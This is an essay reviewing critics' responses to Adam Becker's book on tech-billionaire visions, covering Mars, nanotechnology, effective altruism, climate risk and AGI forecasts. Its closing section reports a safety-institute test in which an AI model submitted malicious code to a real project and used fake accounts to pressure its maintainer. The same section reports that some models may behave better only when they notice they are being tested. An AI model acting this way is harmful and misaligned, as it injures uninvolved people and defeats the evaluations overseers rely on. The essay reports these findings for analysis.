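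The last complaint concerns John Glenn, the astronaut who became a US senator. Many astronauts say that seeing Earth from space changed how they think about the world, which enthusiasts call the Overview Effect. Becker is unimpressed, and notes that Glenn, after going to space, was "implicated in the Keating Five scandal", in which five senators were accused of pressing regulators to go easy on a banker who had given them money. The Space Review's critic objects that Becker doesn't mention the Senate Ethics Committee's finding that Glenn had used poor judgement but had not acted improperly. The omission is unfair to Glenn, but it has no bearing on whether people can live in space, and one senator's conduct would be poor evidence about the Overview Effect anyway.

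### Nanotechnology and long life

Richard Jones has argued with transhumanists about nanotechnology since at least 2005, when he spoke at one of their meetings in San Francisco. In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, he calls Becker's book "scientifically authoritative" and quite fair to the people in it, who get plenty of room to speak for themselves. He names it one of the two best new books he read in 2025. Jones had already published a book against transhumanism, so he was unlikely to be hostile, but he knows nanotechnology better than Becker does.

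That part is the work of Eric Drexler, an engineer who imagined tiny machines that would build things to order from individual molecules. Kurzweil's hopes depend on something like these machines. He thinks anyone who lives to 2029 could live another 500 years, because by then nanomedicine will add more than a year to life expectancy every year. His plan for copying minds onto computers also needs tiny robots that can read a brain from inside.

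Jones sees almost no progress towards Drexler's machines in twenty years. He always thought nanotechnology should work more like biology, and he points out that this approach has since produced a covid vaccine. On Kurzweil's other prediction, he says that US life expectancy is no longer rising steadily and that medicine still has no cure for the brain diseases of old age. Even when life expectancy was rising steadily, Americans gained only a couple of months a year, so Kurzweil's prediction requires progress several times faster than medicine achieved at its best.

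Yet Jones does not call Drexler's machines impossible, a word he reserves for things that break a scientific law, such as perpetual motion machines. He also thinks American scientists unfairly marginalised and even mocked Drexler. Drexler saw early that living cells prove complex machines can exist at that scale, and Jones considers him "interestingly wrong". But Jones rejects the claim by Josh Hall, one of Drexler's supporters, that $1 billion a year for a decade would have made the technology work. If that were true, he says, Europe or East Asia would have done it.

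The Space Review's critic wanted Becker to make this same distinction between "not yet" and "never". Jones doesn't apply it to Mars, though. He calls Musk's plans ridiculous and leaves the explanation to Becker, so his praise adds little to the evidence on space.

The chip designer disagrees with Jones about fairness, complaining that Becker guesses at the motives of billionaires and thinkers and treats his own social justice values as universal truths. Both reviewers could be right, since a writer can quote people at length and still misjudge their motives. Jones accepts Becker's view that fear of death lies behind much of the ideology. That explanation fits Kurzweil well, but neither Becker nor Jones has a way to test it on the others.

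Jones is less dismissive than Becker of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Becker compares a chatbot's apparent consciousness to Elvis Presley's face on burnt toast, a pattern that people read into something with no mind behind it. Jones expects these models to disrupt internet search and advertising and to speed up programming, though he thinks they are far from the all-knowing oracle that Altman describes.

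Jones does agree with Becker that the meaning of AGI has shifted. A decade ago, he says, most people who discussed it meant a machine with its own goals and some kind of consciousness. Becker quotes a newer definition from Silicon Valley, a machine that can do any economically productive work a human does, which Jones finds vague and much weaker. The weaker definition makes it easier for companies to announce success. It also makes the burnt toast irrelevant, because a machine could do most people's jobs, or do a great deal of harm, without being conscious.

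## Replies from effective altruists and people worried about AI

The critics from inside or near these movements object to how Becker describes effective altruism and, above all, to his advice not to worry about AI, but they don't defend the billionaires.

### A review from the edge of the movement

Del Río Rodríguez posted his review of the book's fourth chapter on the Effective Altruism Forum, but he doesn't speak for the movement. He teaches English to adults in north-western Spain and has said on the forum that he wouldn't call himself a "convinced EA". He doesn't consider himself a longtermist or a utilitarian either, and he dislikes calculations like the one that makes $100 worth a trillion lives.

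He still finds the chapter unfair. It contains little about malaria nets or cash transfers to poor families, and it leaves out that MacAskill and Ord, by his account, give away up to 50% and 30% of their incomes. The first omission matters more, because someone who knew effective altruism only from this chapter would learn about the money behind Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford, and very little about malaria. The donations are good evidence that the two philosophers mean what they say, but they don't affect the case against longtermism.

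Del Río Rodríguez also says Becker attacks a crude utilitarianism, in which good ends excuse any means, and links it to Lenin and Mao. He replies that nearly all utilitarians think people should be honest and follow ordinary rules, partly because judging each case afresh goes wrong so often. He is right about utilitarian philosophers. The chapter also recounts how MacAskill vouched for Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, in his dealings with Musk. MacAskill badly misjudged a donor, but that is little evidence of what utilitarians believe.

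### Climate change and the endnotes

Becker writes that Ord and MacAskill are out of step with mainstream scientific opinion on what extreme climate change would do to civilisation. One participant in the discussion under the review looked up the endnotes. One leads to a philosopher's blog post about MacAskill's book, which the participant thought might be a mistake. Another leads to an article by Torres, who had contacted a number of researchers, but neither source is a survey of what climate scientists think.

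In a passage on Goodreads, Ord says he looked at models with up to about 20 degrees of warming and still found substantial habitable areas. Becker responds by quoting Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher on the collapse of civilisations, who says 10 degrees would be a mass extinction event in the long term. Both could be right, since some people might survive an event that destroys a large share of species. Becker has found experts who worry more than Ord does, but he hasn't shown that their view is typical of their field.

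Some commenters partly agreed with him. One said people from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, had told them that the world economy will probably shrink unless emissions fall sharply soon. The same commenter conceded that nobody seems to have polled climate scientists about extinction. Another pointed out that climate change could be an existential risk without killing everyone, if civilisation collapsed and never recovered.

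A third commenter, broadly sympathetic to Becker, did a calculation that bears on another of his complaints, that once longtermists call a threat existential, no lesser threat can outweigh it. The commenter assumes that humanity entered a dangerous period in 1945 and will be fairly safe after about 160 years, once it has several settlements that can survive alone. The commenter also assumes a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe that throws technology back to its state before 1945, so the chance of getting through *n* years is 0.999ⁿ. After a collapse, people would have to repeat the whole 160 years of progress with less coal, oil and uranium, at between a tenth and half of the original speed.

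| Situation | Years still needed | Chance of reaching safety |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 80 | 92% |
| After a collapse, at half speed | 320 | 73% |
| After a collapse, at a tenth of the speed | 1,600 | 20% |

Extinction would eliminate the whole 92%, while a collapse would eliminate 19 to 72 percentage points of it, making a collapse between a fifth and four-fifths as bad. If a climate collapse were ten times as likely as extinction by AI, it would deserve more attention, even from a longtermist. So Becker is wrong that longtermist reasoning rules this out, though the result supports his case for taking climate change more seriously.

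The commenter also uses the settlements to answer Thorstad. Thorstad says humanity could last a billion years only if the yearly risk of extinction averaged no more than one in a billion, which he finds implausible. If two independent settlements each had a yearly risk of one in 100,000, the chance of losing both in the same year would be one in ten billion. The commenter accepts that a war or a hostile AI could reach both. The 0.1% is also a guess, and the commenter's argument depends on self-sufficient settlements, which Becker thinks may never exist.

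### David Wood on the AI chapters

The fullest attack on Becker's treatment of AI is *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, by the futurist David Wood (2025). Wood often shouted at the audiobook's narrator, but he gives "three cheers" to Becker's account of how the billionaires overrate themselves outside their own fields, underestimate how hard it is to settle other planets and disregard their critics. He agrees that many of Kurzweil's predictions have failed and that some believers in the Singularity are casual about present dangers. He accepts Becker's link between Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023 and the Italian Futurist manifesto of 1909, which Wood calls proto-fascist.

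Wood fears that contempt for these men will carry over to the idea that AI could become dangerous, because readers hear that idea from them. Since 2021 he has lectured on what he calls the Singularity Shadow, in which enthusiasts make vague or overconfident claims and critics who notice this dismiss the whole subject. Not everyone interested in the Singularity disliked the book. Socrates (2025), in *Adam Becker on More Everything Forever and Big Tech’s Future Myths*, introduced an interview with Becker by calling the book "sharp, timely, and necessary".

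### Copying the brain

Wood says Becker assumes that building a superintelligence would require completely understanding the human brain and copying it in minute detail. Becker's second chapter, *Machines of Loving Grace*, does spend pages on brains, mainly because Kurzweil did. Kurzweil expected to find the software of intelligence by scanning brains in great detail, and he estimated that 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations a second would match a brain. Becker replies that scans of living brains were hardly sharper in 2024 than in 2000, and that Kurzweil counted the connections between neurons but ignored the work inside them. A 2008 study that Bostrom co-wrote suggested the brain's computing power could be ten million times Kurzweil's upper bound.

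This is good criticism of Kurzweil, but Wood points out that AI companies took another route. Since about 2012, developers have trained large neural networks on data and seen abilities emerge without first having to understand the brain. Becker knows about these networks and says they resemble a brain about as much as a raincloud emoji resembles a storm. That is a weakness only if a machine must resemble a brain to be capable, which is the point in dispute.

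Wood exaggerates Becker's assumption. Becker writes that AGI is a long way off *if* it needs something with the power of a brain and an equivalent of its connections to a body. He also mentions theoretical arguments that sufficiently powerful ordinary computers could run an AGI, though he says this might be prohibitively difficult in practice. But Wood is right that Becker barely examines the method companies were already using.

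### Intelligence as a single quantity

Psychologists use *g* for a supposed general intelligence that underlies people's scores on different tests. Becker quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who calls *g* a "statistical myth". Without such a measure, Becker argues, nobody can say what it would mean for one machine to be twice as intelligent as another, or for intelligence to explode. He told Hendrix that he doesn't think general intelligence exists, and he told Keen On America that fears of extinction come partly from the belief that it does.

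Wood replies by imagining a chimpanzee who reassures the others that no single number *h* captures all the ways humans outperform them. Even if the chimpanzee is right about *h*, humans would still end up in charge.

The best support for Wood comes from a passage that Becker himself quotes. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine would be enough to start the runaway cycle that Vinge later described. Good's argument works without *g*, because it needs only a machine that is better than people at many separate things.

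Becker has a stronger argument about the speed of the process. He cites a 2022 study from MIT and the University of Brasília, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in weather forecasting, protein folding, oil exploration, chess and Go. This is a good reason to expect slower progress than Kurzweil does. But computers still overtook the best human chess players in 1997, so the finding is a poor reason to expect progress to stop below human ability.

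### Exponential growth

Wood is astonished that Becker spends so long on trends such as Moore's law, but Becker's evidence on how much research it takes to keep the trend going is some of the best in the chapter. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew about two-million-fold at a steady rate, but economists found that keeping up that rate took 18 times as much research effort by the end of the period as at the start. They also found that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing steadily.

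Kurzweil responds to such limits by arguing that as each technology levels off, a new one takes over. Becker replies that the new one may not arrive on time, and gives the human speed record as an example. Trains went faster than horses, and then cars, planes and rockets each raised the record. Three Apollo 10 astronauts reached 24,816 miles per hour on 26 May 1969, and nobody had gone faster by the time Becker wrote.

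Yet the speed record started at about 35 miles per hour, the top speed of a horse, and rose 700-fold before it stopped. Becker shows convincingly that every exponential trend ends, but not how far a trend will go first. Wood wants to know whether AI can improve enough to help design better AI, which doesn't require progress to follow any particular curve.

The economists' finding makes Wood's question more pressing. Becker says growth has continued only because the number of researchers kept rising, and that this can't last. AI that did research would add to that number, but it might run into the same shortage of easy ideas. Wood lists better chips, synthetic data and new designs as possible ways forward, but this doesn't rule out such a shortage.

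### What uncertainty justifies

Becker ends his case against Kurzweil by saying that nobody knows what it would take to build a machine that can do everything a person can. Kurzweil names a year, 2045, so he does need extraordinary evidence.

According to Wood, Becker then treats the same ignorance as a reason not to worry when researchers won't give a probability of catastrophe, and he sides with the sceptic when experts disagree. Wood compares him to climate deniers who point to disagreements between forecasts and conclude that there is plenty of time.

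This is Wood's strongest charge. If nobody knows what AGI requires, then nobody knows that it is far away, but Becker quotes the zoologist Matthew Cobb predicting that the Singularity will remain science fiction for decades or centuries. Becker himself tells a story that fits Wood's argument. In early 2020 he read a tweet that correctly warned that covid cases in the United States would reach the hundreds of thousands by the end of March. It seemed so unlikely that he looked for reasons to disbelieve it, and when he found no obvious flaw he went on with his day.

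Becker also reasons differently about the climate, where he faults Ord and MacAskill for being too confident that the worst won't happen. He has a partial defence in the fourth chapter, where, according to Del Río Rodríguez, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says surveys about AI risk lack the evidence and agreement behind climate science and concern a concept that nobody has defined. This justifies putting less trust in the numbers, but not acting as though the risk were zero.

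### Discrediting the person

Finally, Wood charges that Becker uses a thinker's mistakes on one subject to dismiss his warnings on another. In Wood's account, Becker suggests that readers may ignore Bostrom on AI because he has made what Wood calls shocking statements about race, and Musk because he thinks it would be fairly easy to make Mars habitable. Kordahl's complaint about guilt by association is similar, but Wood's concerns thinkers' own opinions rather than their associations.

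The second chapter gives this charge less support than the others. Becker relies there on Bostrom's 2008 study as evidence against Kurzweil, which he wouldn't do if he thought Bostrom's views on race disqualified everything else. He goes through Kurzweil's failed predictions, which is fair because Kurzweil's authority depends on his record, and he also reports Kurzweil's successes on chess computers and military drones. Musk's error about Mars is a fair reason not to take his word on AI. Wood accuses Becker of ignoring the international panel of experts that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio assembled, and Musk's error would be a bad reason to do that.

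Wood is also unconvincing on a smaller point. He says Becker expects an AI that can examine its own thinking to be kinder, and objects that some people who can do this are psychopaths. But in the second chapter, Kurzweil is the one who expects superintelligent machines to respect humans, and Becker answers that "not all children feel that way about their parents".

### Becker's later position

No public reply by Becker to Wood or Del Río Rodríguez has turned up. Later in 2025, he reviewed Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for The Atlantic under the headline "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". He then discussed the book with Karpf in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*. In his notes on the conversation, Karpf writes that the book's basic problem is that Yudkowsky and Soares can't define intelligence.

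This repeats the argument about *g*, and Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer to it. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, they describe the chess program Stockfish, which defends its pieces, lays traps and wins. It can beat a person whether or not anyone has defined intelligence. They are content to say that it "wants" to win, because training a system to succeed produces behaviour of that kind.

### The dispute in December 2026

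The evidence since publication has gone against Becker's forecasts. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) puts the figure at up to 27 hours for public models, on newer and harder tasks with checkable answers. It was about an hour in March 2025, a month before Becker's book came out. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

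Becker quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warned in 2024 that another "AI winter" might be close, but none came. Becker also told Hendrix that companies would claim to have AGI and that "It's going to suck." Jones's expectation that language models would speed up programming has held up much better. The models reached this level without anyone copying a brain or settling what general intelligence is, which weakens the two arguments Becker relied on most.

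Becker's warning that exponential trends end also applies to the one METR reports. METR finds that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year, which can't go on for ever. But less than two more years of that growth would take models from 27-hour tasks to tasks of about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. Even if the trend ended soon afterwards, it could already have changed how people do AI research.

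A test in July 2026 bears on whether the dangers are merely hypothetical. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This supports Wood's argument that an AI may recognise harm and go ahead anyway.

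Becker can no longer dismiss harmful conduct by AI as science fiction, but neither finding makes extinction likely. The tasks behind METR's 27-hour figure have checkable answers, which much real work lacks, and the model still fails half of them. The model in the institute's test had internet access, and its safeguards against cyberattacks were off, as Anthropic (October 2026) notes in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better only because they noticed. To kill everyone, an AI would have to pursue a harmful aim for far longer than a test lasts and defeat all the people and other AI systems that tried to stop it. How likely that is depends on how well developers can control models much stronger than these, which neither Wood nor Becker has measured.
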